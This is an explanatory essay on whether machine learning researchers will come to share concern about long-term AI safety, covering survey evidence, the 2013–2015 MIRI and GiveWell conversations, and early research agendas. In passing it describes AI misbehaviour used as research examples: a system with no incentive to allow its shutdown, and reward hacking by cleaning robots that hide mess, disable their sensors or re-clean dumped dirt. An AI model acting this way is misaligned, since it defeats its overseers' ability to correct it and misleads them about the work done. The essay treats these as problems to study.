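# Will concern for long-term AI safety become common among machine learning researchers?

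## What counts as concern for long-term AI safety, and how it can be measured

Long-term AI safety is work on preventing severe, possibly irreversible harm from AI systems much more capable than existing ones. The worry is that developers may one day build systems that outperform people at almost everything, that such systems may pursue goals nobody intended, and that people may no longer be able to correct them or switch them off. The worst feared outcomes, called existential risks, are human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the technical work is called alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend.

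Machine learning, the branch of AI behind all the leading systems of recent years, is the field in which a program learns a task from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Machine learning researchers are the people who publish or build its methods, in universities and companies. Since about 2013, people worried about the long-term dangers of AI have disagreed over whether these researchers would come to share the worry once the risks became concrete, or whether it would stay a minority position. This led to a second dispute, over whether worried people should join mainstream machine learning and try to shape it from inside. Settling the first dispute requires defining "sharing the worry", because a researcher can share it in one sense and not in another.

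### Four meanings of concern

In the weakest sense, concern is a belief: a researcher assigns a real probability to catastrophe. AI Impacts, a research group, has asked about this in a series of surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The survey asked some of them what probability they put on future AI advances causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Respondents could answer "5%" without committing to do anything about the risk.

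Concern can also mean thinking that safety research deserves more priority than it gets. The same survey included a question about this, but it defined safety research broadly. The examples included long-term existential risk, work on making algorithms easier to interpret, policy research and, in one version, methods for reducing bias. A researcher who cares a lot about biased hiring software but never thinks about extinction could sincerely answer that safety research should be prioritized "much more".

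Asking researchers to name their greatest worry is a stricter test of concern. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance can truthfully answer "disinformation" because it is more likely and already happening. The result also depends on how the survey team sorts the replies. O'Donovan and colleagues used separate categories for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, and human disempowerment, so a reader who considers these one worry would have to add them together. Such differences in method partly explain why the results of published surveys look so different.

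In the most demanding sense, concern means action, either working on the problem or taking a public stand on it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it. Pollsters then used the same sentence as a survey question. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it in July 2023, and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Agreeing in a poll only expresses a view about priorities, and many people who would do that would not sign the statement under their own names, where colleagues and employers could see it.

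Belief in the risk can be common while action on it stays rare, for several reasons. Changing research topic takes years, far longer than stating a probability. A researcher may think the problem is real but see no way to make progress on it yet, or may think other people are better placed to try. Grace (2017) also pointed out in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that someone who expects an extremely bad outcome may consider the situation hopeless and therefore not support safety research.

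People who consider a safety problem important do not always think it should take priority now. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable. These answers are consistent, and the word "today" probably explains much of the difference, since respondents can think a problem is serious but too early to work on.

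Researchers can also work on safety without being concerned about long-term risks. They may study how neural networks represent information out of curiosity, or take a safety position because it is a good job. Counts of safety papers are therefore an imperfect measure of concern, though they have the advantage of not requiring a survey.

### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

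Two researchers may disagree about long-term AI safety because they have different expectations about how likely a loss of control is, how soon the relevant systems will arrive, and how hard the problem will be to fix. They may also agree on all of that but have different values. One may think the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, a view called longtermism, while the other gives most weight to people alive now.

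Researchers also disagree about what good research is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) draws on the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who contrasted an engineering approach with a philosophical one. The engineering approach starts from failures that existing systems already show, or from small ones that will predictably get worse. The philosophical approach starts from the limit of very advanced systems and allows thought experiments that would be implausible with present technology. Someone trained in the engineering approach may not regard a paper that takes the philosophical approach as research at all, whatever probability they assign to catastrophe.

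In practice, the two kinds of disagreement are mixed together. Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers, and sorted common objections into "technical" and "priority" ones. "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" is a technical objection that evidence could in principle settle. "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" counts as a priority objection, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. But this objection combines a forecast that AGI is far away with a judgement that distance makes it not worth worrying about. A researcher could stop believing the forecast and still hold the judgement.

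The distinction matters because researchers' factual views and their values may converge at different speeds. New systems give all researchers evidence about dates and capabilities at once. Benchmark results have no bearing on how much future people count, and a field's standards for good research probably change more slowly, through training and peer review. The survey record fits this only partly. ChatGPT appeared in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the respondents' combined forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task became 13 years earlier. The median probability of extinction stayed at 5%. Both are empirical matters, so even factual views do not seem to converge together.

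Field also tested persuasion directly. Participants rated nine statements, read one of four short texts (one of them a control that did not mention AGI or existential risk), and rated the statements again. The shifts were small, and the data were too weak to establish any effect. The small shifts might reflect settled worldviews, as Field suggests, but they might equally reflect how little argument a short excerpt can contain.

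### A horizon that moved closer

In 2013, "long-term" fairly described both the expected arrival of advanced AI and the harm it might cause. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), an expert survey first released about a decade before it was reposted in 2025, described a concern "in some quarters" about superintelligent AI arriving "in a few decades". The AI Impacts surveys track a related milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 forecast also gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

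Later sources put some of the relevant abilities even closer in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that current trends, if extrapolated, suggest research-level performance across specialised scientific domains within a few years, though it stresses that experts disagree about the timing. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed on timelines, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

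The name "long-term AI safety" has stuck, although the AI systems that could cause this kind of harm are now expected sooner. Someone who expects such systems within ten years does not need longtermism to worry about them, because the people at risk are already alive. "It is too early" was a reasonable objection in 2013, but it now depends on a contested forecast. Questionnaires about long-term concern can also miss worried researchers, because someone alarmed about the next two years may reasonably deny being concerned about the long term.

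### Reading a survey of researchers

Much confusion comes from the difference between a median and a share. The median is the middle answer when all answers are ranked by size, while a share is the percentage of people whose answers reach a chosen cutoff. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100% among possible long-run effects of HLMI, the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%. In the same responses, 58% of people gave that outcome at least 5%, 38% gave it at least 10%, and about one in ten gave it at least 25%. A journalist could accurately report either that the typical researcher sees a one-in-twenty chance of disaster or that more than a third see at least a one-in-ten chance. Whether concern is "common" is a question about shares, so the answer depends on the cutoff.

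Wording can matter as much as the line. In the 2023 survey the median for extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" was 5%. Another group of respondents had a question about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, and there the median was 10%. The second event is only one of the ways in which the first could happen, so its probability ought to be no higher. Dates are even less stable:

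- Respondents gave HLMI an even chance by 2047, but the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, only by 2116. Grace and colleagues cannot fully explain the gap, and the two sets of questions did differ in other ways.
- Those who named a number of years for a given probability put the even chance of HLMI 17 years away. Those who named a probability for a given number of years put it 34 years away.

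In an extreme case that Grace and colleagues cite from another study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw example odds of other unlikely events. But adding bias reduction to a survey question's examples of safety research made no significant difference to how much respondents wanted that research prioritized.

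O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that it treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and reveals little about how uncertain or varied their opinions are. This seems largely right as a criticism of forecasting, and Grace and colleagues also warn that AI experts have no known skill at forecasting in general. The objection matters less when the aim is to measure what researchers believe, since a poor forecaster can still report a worry accurately. The wording effects are a more serious problem, because they suggest that many respondents have no settled number to report.

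Surveys can also suffer from non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer differ in opinion from those who do not. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes two researchers who were invited to take the 2023 survey and did not. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that she generally ignores requests for work from strangers. Refusals like Dietterich's bias the result because they depend on opinion, while refusals like Mitchell's do so only if people who ignore such requests happen to think differently from those who answer.

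A low response rate can leave the share of researchers who are concerned very uncertain. Suppose a survey team invites 1,000 researchers, 150 answer, and 75 of those, or 50%, are concerned. Without further assumptions, the team can conclude only that the share among all 1,000 is between 7.5%, if none of the 850 who did not answer are concerned, and 92.5%, if all of them are.

Suppose that concerned people answer at twice the rate of others. Since equal numbers of each answered, the people invited must include twice as many unconcerned people as concerned ones, and the true share of concerned people is about 33%. If unconcerned people answer at twice the rate instead, the true share is about 67%. For it to be as low as 10%, concerned people would have to answer at nine times the rate of others. That is possible, but only if nearly everyone who was not already worried chose not to answer.

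The invented response rate of 15% matches that of the real 2023 survey. Its organisers paid respondents $50 and described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, so that few people could decide whether to respond based on their opinions. They also compared samples of people who did and didn't respond. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The shortage of senior people doesn't seem to matter much, since AI Impacts found that 59% of the highly cited respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

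Such checks cover career and location, but not the opinions of people who did not respond. The direction of the bias is also disputed. Critics of the AI Impacts surveys suspect that too many respondents were alarmed, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. The 2023 data partly support the critics, since respondents who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction, against 5% for those who had thought little. But only about one respondent in ten claimed to have thought about it "a great deal", so committed worriers probably did not dominate the sample. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues avoids probabilities by asking about the single greatest worry, but it is more exposed to non-response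 bias. Of 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started it and 5,318 (about 5%) completed it, and its organisers assume some self-selection.

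## 2013 to 2015: the first dispute over whether AI researchers could be persuaded

On 27 October 2013, five people met to discuss the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit doing mathematical research on the safety of advanced AI. Two of them worked there, Eliezer Yudkowsky as a research fellow and Luke Muehlhauser as executive director. The visitors were Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and later the head of the AI company Anthropic. None of them dismissed the risks of advanced AI, but they disagreed about whether the people building it would ever take those risks seriously. They argued almost entirely from personal experience and from history as they remembered it. MIRI (2014)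 edited and paraphrased the transcript before publishing it, so quotations from it may not be the speakers' exact words.

### Why Yudkowsky expected little help

Yudkowsky observed that hardly anyone was doing serious work on "Friendly AI", MIRI's name for advanced AI whose goals are good for people. He did not expect this to change, so he concluded that MIRI would have to do the research itself. Steinhardt objected that people would want AI to pursue goals too complicated to write down, which would give researchers a reason to find ways for systems to learn goals from people. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on this, Steinhardt could not name anyone, and Yudkowsky said he believed that was "still going to be true in 30 years". Steinhardt then recalled a program that had inferred an expert driver's goals from watching the driving. Yudkowsky objected, fairly, that the programmers had told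 the system in advance which kinds of road to distinguish, but he had not heard of the research before, which is a reason to doubt how much of the field's work he knew about.

The visitors asked why academics would fail where MIRI might succeed. Yudkowsky's most specific answer was that people who proposed ways to make AI safe did not attack their own proposals. In computer security and cryptography, he said, researchers routinely try to break the schemes they invent. When he started out, he had discarded about ten of his own ideas this way, and he thought other people did not do even that much.

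Karnofsky replied that criticising one's own ideas is standard practice, and that people probably skipped it here because they did not take the subject seriously or think hard about it. He added that a field can be self-critical even when its individual members are not. Steinhardt suggested ignoring the quality of newcomers' proposals for at least their first 100 hours. He compared judging them sooner to judging Yudkowsky by how well he could implement a machine learning algorithm, a skill he had spent no time developing. Amodei thought the argument circular, because Yudkowsky's only evidence that he had a rare skill came from the subject whose importance was in dispute. He asked for an example from any other subject and did not get one.

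These replies seem stronger than the argument. Yudkowsky partly withdrew it later in MIRI's transcript, where he said he had started out assuming the problem was too hard for his early ideas to solve, not that he had been especially self-critical. He fell back on the observation that nobody was doing good work, and said that he did not know why and assumed it would continue. This was a sensible default forecast for the next few years, but it gave no reason to think the pattern would continue after a large change in what AI systems could do.

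### The watershed theory

The rival forecast was that researchers would start to worry later. On this theory, nobody takes the matter seriously now, but everyone will after a "watershed moment" when people agree that advanced AI is imminent. Yudkowsky described the theory as one he had encountered before, and Amodei said he had offered it too. Nobody in MIRI's transcript defended it at length. Karnofsky thought it might be true but saw no need to wait, since he believed MIRI could already raise the profile of the issue among the right academics. Yudkowsky allowed that such an event might happen in 30 years, and that the failings he saw in researchers might then disappear.

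The trigger in this theory is agreement about timing. Yudkowsky discussed accidents separately. He said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of gradually larger AI disasters that people could plot on charts before superintelligence arrived. He did not expect one, because he thought a system able to improve itself would become far more capable too suddenly. So even the most pessimistic participant accepted that visible failures (harmful or alarming acts by AI systems that the public learns of and that fall short of catastrophe) could help a great deal if enough of them happened in time.

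If researchers become concerned about safety late, their concern is useful only if safety work done late can succeed. Karnofsky thought it could, and that it might even work better than early work, because researchers would have more advanced AI to help them and real systems to experiment on. Trying to solve the hardest problems by pure theory in 2013 seemed odd to him. In the summary of disagreements that MIRI (2014) published alongside the transcript, Yudkowsky answered that development might be faster and harder to control than people would like, and that by the time the tools were much better, there might be no time left to use them.

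The two sides also differed over how much concern would be enough. Yudkowsky thought developers had to build safety into a system from the start, which would require a project with far more concern than any he could see. If he was right, a small group of concerned researchers could not make up for an indifferent field, and a watershed a few years before advanced AI might come too late. Steinhardt described a trade-off between technical safety research and outreach. More research beforehand would let a project add safety later in development, while building it in from the start would need the least research but much more outreach. If Steinhardt was right, a small group could partly make up for the field's indifference.

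### Karnofsky's case for recruiting the field

Karnofsky thought academics lacked only one relevant thing, cause neutrality, which means choosing what to work on by how much good it would do rather than by prior interest or training. In his view, brilliant researchers picked their problems somewhat randomly and then worked on them very well. He concluded that MIRI only had to get good researchers interested in AI safety for some reason, without making them cause-neutral, and their ordinary skills would be enough. Yudkowsky answered that cause neutrality was one of about six missing things, and that Karnofsky should expect to overrate it because he had the most experience with it. Karnofsky said that neither side's claim was testable.

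He also thought the problem was too big for MIRI and had to become a whole field, like string theory, with a decentralised and diverse community of excellent academics. He thought the best path was to convince Steinhardt's community of working AI researchers that the danger was real, and to persuade them to be careful and to work on it.

Muehlhauser did not see why they disagreed, since engaging academics was already a large part of his job and Yudkowsky had just lectured at MIT. They differed over which academics to approach, with MIRI leaning towards mathematicians, and over how much of the work to do in public. Yudkowsky could not imagine everyone knowing how to build safe advanced AI unless someone had known how to build an unsafe version five years earlier. He estimated that 90% of the work would be building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard, so publishing it could also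 help careless developers. Karnofsky pointed out that people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until they were ready, often with governments taking control of it.

They also disagreed about how to hand a problem to an academic. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a clear description in English was enough, because academics learn to formalise problems once they understand them. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would usually have to solve 50% to 80% of a problem before anyone else could take it on. MIRI's transcript includes something close to a test of these views. Yudkowsky described a problem in words: design an AI that pursues a goal but has no incentive to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. Steinhardt offered several formal versions, and Yudkowsky objected that they avoided the conflict between the goal and the button. After a long exchange, Steinhardt said he understood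 the problem but did not think it was the right one to work on yet. One conversation proves little, but Steinhardt was a capable and sympathetic listener, so his difficulty with the description supports Yudkowsky's view more than his own.

### The historical analogies

Steinhardt thought the two sides roughly agreed on how difficult the technical problem was and disagreed about "various sociological things". The published summary, which Steinhardt drafted and in which Yudkowsky wrote his own versions of his positions, only partly supports this. Of the twelve disagreements MIRI lists, eight concern how AI systems will work or when to tackle the technical problems, and four concern academics and society. In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), held that January, Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky whether their whole dispute stemmed from how each pictured AI developing,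 and Karnofsky said it was possible. On the sociological questions, both sides relied mostly on comparisons with other technologies.

Yudkowsky's main example was the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to get people to take the nuclear chain reaction seriously. Enrico Fermi was reluctantly persuaded, Albert Einstein sent a letter to President Roosevelt, and Roosevelt paid attention. Yudkowsky thought no president would do so now. When he repeated this in January 2014, Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that the world had gained many institutions, and many people with the money and freedom to think about unusual dangers. Yudkowsky agreed that this should have helped but asked for evidence that it had. Amodei had offered an example the previous October, saying that the geneticist George Church had written to President Obama and received $100 million. When Yudkowsky questioned this, Amodei conceded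 that he was speaking metaphorically and that it had taken more than one letter.

The Szilard story has a larger problem as a model for safety, because the government believed the warning and responded by building the bomb. Yudkowsky came close to this point when he said that AI leaders might get money from politicians by presenting AI as a defence against terrorists, but that he was less sure anyone could explain AI safety to them. Believing that a technology will be very powerful can lead people to speed it up, so persuading researchers or governments that advanced AI is near may not make them more careful.

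Amodei gave more encouraging examples. He said that NASA took asteroids seriously, even though he put the risk at something like one in ten million per year. He said it also took seriously the danger that colliding space debris could set off a chain reaction and make space very hard to reach. The asteroid example shows that an institution can attend to an unlikely disaster, but NASA's work does not create the asteroid risk, so its staff can worry about it without doubting the value of what they do. Yudkowsky instead attributed the difference in how asteroids and AI are treated to how easy each danger is to understand. He ranked asteroids as the easiest, followed by climate change, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI, and thought that governments stopped being able to understand the dangers somewhere between biotechnology and nanotechnology.

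Biotechnology is the closer comparison because its researchers create the risk. Amodei believed that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had for a time declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns, and that people there had worried more than he thought was justified. Yudkowsky replied that one worried person on a committee might be enough to block funding. Even if Amodei remembered correctly, his example is about a funder, and biologists may not have shared its caution.

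Yudkowsky cited nanotechnology as a precedent for failure. Foresight, an organisation that promoted the subject, had tried to engage academics, and he said it had not worked. Amodei thought Foresight was wrong, at least about very small computers, which would need a second invention to avoid producing too much heat. If he was right, the academics who ignored Foresight had shown good judgement, so the example could not settle the dispute between people who disagreed about nanotechnology. Karnofsky said it would be good to find out how dangerous technologies had played out in the past. Until someone did, the analogies mostly illustrated what each person already believed.

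### Starting from badly engineered systems

Steinhardt and Muehlhauser returned to the question of persuasion on 21 January 2014, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase. Muehlhauser thought the obstacle was inferential distance, the number of steps of argument between a listener and a conclusion. A researcher would tell him that AI was 300 years away, admit to having read nothing on the question, and not want to spend time on it. Steinhardt thought that cultural distance and poor communication might be bigger problems. He disagreed with some of the first claims he saw on MIRI's website, including the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. Yet he considered AI safety really important, so researchers could evidently come to that view without first accepting MIRI's more controversial claims.

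He would have started the argument with badly engineered systems. Poor engineering leads to bad outcomes, and people increasingly rely on autonomous systems, so researchers need to learn how to prevent unacceptable errors. The argument could then move gradually from existing systems to the more complex ones of a few decades later. He advised MIRI to show researchers a well-identified "next core difficulty" instead of arguing that the whole area was important in the long term. A good measure of progress would also help, since people tend to work on what they can evaluate. One problem he had in mind was turning the properties people intuitively want from a program into formal requirements. Researchers already had methods for proving that a program met such requirements, but few were working on how to write them.

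Muehlhauser had drafted a similar pitch under the name "trustworthy autonomous programs". Some people he knew feared that it would draw researchers into work of hardly any value, and MIRI's workshops gave him some reason to agree. People who treated MIRI's problems as interesting puzzles could work all day on something close to what MIRI cared about and contribute nothing. By far the most new progress came from people who asked how an AI would use the result. This is probably the best evidence anyone offered against Karnofsky's view that researchers' reasons for joining do not matter, but it is weak because MIRI was judging work on its own unusual problems. Steinhardt did not think that decision theory, one of those problems, was likely to be relevant to AI safety at all.

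They also disagreed about whether forecasts affect research. Steinhardt said that his choice of work depended little on whether AI was 20, 50 or 100 years away, because he could already point to the next fundamental problems. He said a ten-year timeline might change this, but he thought one very unlikely. Muehlhauser was astonished, and Steinhardt granted that such estimates should influence which subfield a person enters. If most researchers think as Steinhardt did, moving the expected date from 50 years away to 25 would not change most people's work, and the watershed theory would require a very large change in expectations.

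### What the field rewarded

GiveWell interviewed several senior computer scientists in the months after the October meeting. Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014) that advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. He considered computer viruses and privacy more serious, but said it made sense to think "at least a little bit" about the longer term. Thomas Dietterich sounded more worried in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014). He described the AI community as concerned about the potential societal risks of advanced AI, though "societal risks" can include much more than loss of control.

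Stuart Russell, who was already worried about the risks of AI, gave the fullest explanation of why his colleagues were not. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he said that some associated the subject with science fiction and people without technical credentials, while others saw it as an attack on their field by people afraid of technology. Most were busy with near-term problems. Above all, there was no technical framework for studying the risks, and he proposed a retreat of about a dozen researchers to start creating one. This account makes Karnofsky's claim about cause neutrality look too simple. A researcher who chose problems purely by their importance might still avoid one that offered no way to make progress, and defensiveness is a separate obstacle.

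By 2015 Karnofsky was managing director of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and in March and April he discussed the state of machine learning with Steinhardt, Amodei and the researcher Chris Olah. *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) lists complaints about what the field rewarded. Steinhardt said that a PhD student who wanted a top academic job needed about 15 first-author papers, or three for each year of graduate school. Because people often just counted papers at the two main conferences, an exceptional paper earned little more credit than an adequate one. The conferences' software often assigned a paper to the person who had written the most recent related one, so authors wrote defensively and kept to small advances. They also assumed that every paper needed an experiment in which their algorithm beat another one, though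 researchers often computed the scores in very different ways.

Someone starting on long-term safety in 2015 would have had few earlier papers to build on and no agreed benchmark to beat. A student could believe the problem was important and still have good career reasons to avoid it. Neither Yudkowsky nor Karnofsky had stressed this explanation for the shortage of work, which does not assume that researchers lacked skill or altruism. Moving to a company would not necessarily have helped, since Amodei said some people in industry felt similar pressure towards small advances. Olah worried that the companies hiring much of the academic deep learning community might publish less and favour short-term goals.

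Open Philanthropy's notes also support Yudkowsky's view that safety received little attention. According to the notes, the field spent "very little time" thinking about the effects of its work on society. Some researchers worked on fairness, on making a system's reasoning understandable, and on getting systems to state their confidence correctly, but far more worked on accuracy. These were the impressions of three people, all of whom wanted the field to change but thought its problems were much smaller than those of biology. Their proposed remedies included fellowships for more thoughtful researchers, changes to peer review, and a new institute with different incentives. These proposals all rest on the assumption that researchers' attention follows money and careers, and can shift without a watershed.

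The same notes describe a common type of machine learning paper. An existing algorithm can do one task but not a related one, so researchers modify it and show on a toy example that the new version can do both. A safety problem could serve as the related task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Steinhardt, Amodei and Olah co-wrote with others the following year, took much the same approach.

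### What later evidence could test

Yudkowsky tried to make his pessimism testable during the October meeting. According to MIRI's transcript, he predicted that nobody could persuade the field strongly enough of the orthogonality thesis, although he would not be too surprised to be wrong. He was more confident that nobody could persuade it of the "fragility of value", the claim that a future that gets even a tenth of human values wrong may lose most of its worth. Muehlhauser specified that persuading the field meant persuading a majority of top AI researchers. Amodei would have been surprised if the whole field did not accept the orthogonality thesis once someone described it plainly. A survey of authors at the main conferences could test both predictions.

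The 30-year forecast that nobody would be working on how AI systems could learn human goals runs until 2043, but it could be proved wrong much sooner if researchers publish many papers on the subject or if, as Steinhardt expected, companies start training systems on goals inferred from people. Testing the complaint about self-criticism would require checking whether researchers publish attacks on their own and one another's safety methods, which a count of papers would not show.

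Amodei thought the technical dispute was mainly about how hard it would be to see what an AI system was doing internally, and whether developers would bother to look. Yudkowsky expected developers to get systems working before trying to understand them, and to use them anyway if understanding them proved too hard. Steinhardt thought the need to debug systems would make developers understand them better. Checking how well developers understood later systems when they released them could directly test these views.

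Karnofsky's argument is easier to test than he believed. If cause neutrality is all that academics lack, then people who take up safety for a salary, for a publication or out of curiosity should do about as useful work as people who fear a catastrophe. Muehlhauser's experience at the workshops suggests they will not. The difficulty is finding judges of usefulness whom both sides would accept.

Testing the watershed theory requires tracking over time when researchers expect advanced AI and how many of them worry about it or work on its safety. If the expected date comes much closer and the number of concerned researchers does not change, that would be strong evidence against the theory. The AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023 look like an early result of this kind, because the forecast date moved closer and the median probability of extinction did not change. But the new date was still more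 than 20 years away, so a supporter of the theory could reply that the watershed had not yet come. Supporters can always make that reply unless someone defines "imminent" in advance. Steinhardt's ten years seems a reasonable threshold.

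## From 2015: people concerned about the long term join machine learning

In early January 2015, leading AI researchers and people worried about the long term met at a conference in Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit concerned with existential risks, organised the conference and published an open letter on 11 January. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers signed at first, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Four days later, Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation for grants to fund the research the letter called for, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. Karnofsky had argued in 2013 that AI safety had to become a whole field, and these efforts were a first large-scale attempt to make it one.

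The letter was short and mild. Its signatories wrote that AI could bring huge benefits, recommended more research on making increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", and explained that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. Prominent signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Steinhardt, but also Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the most influential researchers in deep learning. Tom Mitchell signed, although he had told GiveWell a year earlier that he saw little cause for concern in the coming decades. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and a public critic of long-term worries, also signed.

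More than 11,000 people eventually signed. Signing expressed at most the view that safety research deserved some priority, and both Yudkowsky and Etzioni could agree to the text, so the signatures are very little evidence of how many signers feared a catastrophe. They did show that senior researchers would put their names next to those of people whom some of their colleagues associated with science fiction, according to Russell a year earlier.

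A longer document with the same title, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), describes the research that the signatories had in mind. It groups the computer science questions under verification (whether engineers built a system correctly), validity (whether they built the right system), security (protection against attacks) and control (whether people can still fix a system once it is running). A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible has a validity problem. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up over and over. A mathematical proof that the robot meets its requirement would not help, because the requirement is wrong.

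Russell and his co-authors listed these questions as short-term priorities, then returned to the same themes for much more capable systems, including systems that modify themselves. They defended the long-term research by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. They thought few researchers would confidently call the probability of human-level AI negligible, given that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. This seems a good argument for spending a modest amount, provided that the research helps, but nobody in 2015 could promise that robustness research would make a superhuman system safer, the way an insurer promises to pay after a fire.

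### Steinhardt's two questions

In 2014, Steinhardt advised MIRI to start from badly engineered systems. He did so himself in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, his 2015 essay for other researchers. He asked first whether AI deserved as much care as engineers give to a bridge, and then whether it needed further precautions.

Steinhardt answered the first question with a firm yes, because he thought machine learning did not yet offer even an ordinary level of safety. Its models were opaque, and they had no separable parts, so any change could affect the whole model. They were also fragile. One program for recognising names in text was 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% accurate on another that looked similar. Researchers also had few ways to tell in advance whether a model would work in a new situation. Steinhardt expected hardly any readers to dispute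 these faults, but he saw very little work on them compared with capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more.

He tentatively answered yes to the second question. He listed several ways advanced AI might harm a large part of the world's population, including cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, sudden mass unemployment, and a powerful system pursuing too narrow a goal. Each seemed unlikely to him but not implausible, and he thought the total risk might be large.

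The most original part of the essay is probably its explanation of why such systems would be hard to control. A machine that learns something false about the world will make wrong predictions and can notice the mistake, but a machine that learns the wrong values may never get evidence that they are wrong. Knowledge, and therefore capability, should be easier to improve than values. Steinhardt still rejected the strongest form of the orthogonality thesis, but he reached much the same conclusion through this argument.

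He answered the objection that it was too early to worry by saying that researchers already understood some of the risks and could do useful work on them. He proposed research on algorithms that learn values from people, learning from incomplete or unreliable supervision, and methods for making a system's reasoning visible, among other topics. He thought much of this work would also make existing systems more usable. He did not argue about when advanced AI would arrive, and had said that his choice of work hardly depended on it.

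### The cleaning robot

In June 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Paul Christiano and John Schulman, published a similar agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt et al. 2016). The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that can result from poor design. It argues that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could lead to needless speculation. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and described most earlier discussion of AI safety as "very hypothetical and speculative".

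An imaginary robot that cleans offices illustrates the paper's five problems:

- Avoiding negative side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and its designers never told it that vases matter.
- Avoiding reward hacking. Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision or covers the mess up.
- Scalable oversight. It has to tell rubbish from lost property, but nobody wants a robot that asks about every object.
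- Safe exploration. It should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift. Habits that it learned in a factory may be unsafe in an office.

Researchers had already published a good deal on safe exploration and distributional shift, but much less on side effects and reward hacking. Most of the work on reward hacking was theoretical. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" put all five problems in one list, and so presented the less familiar ones as the same kind of research as the established ones.

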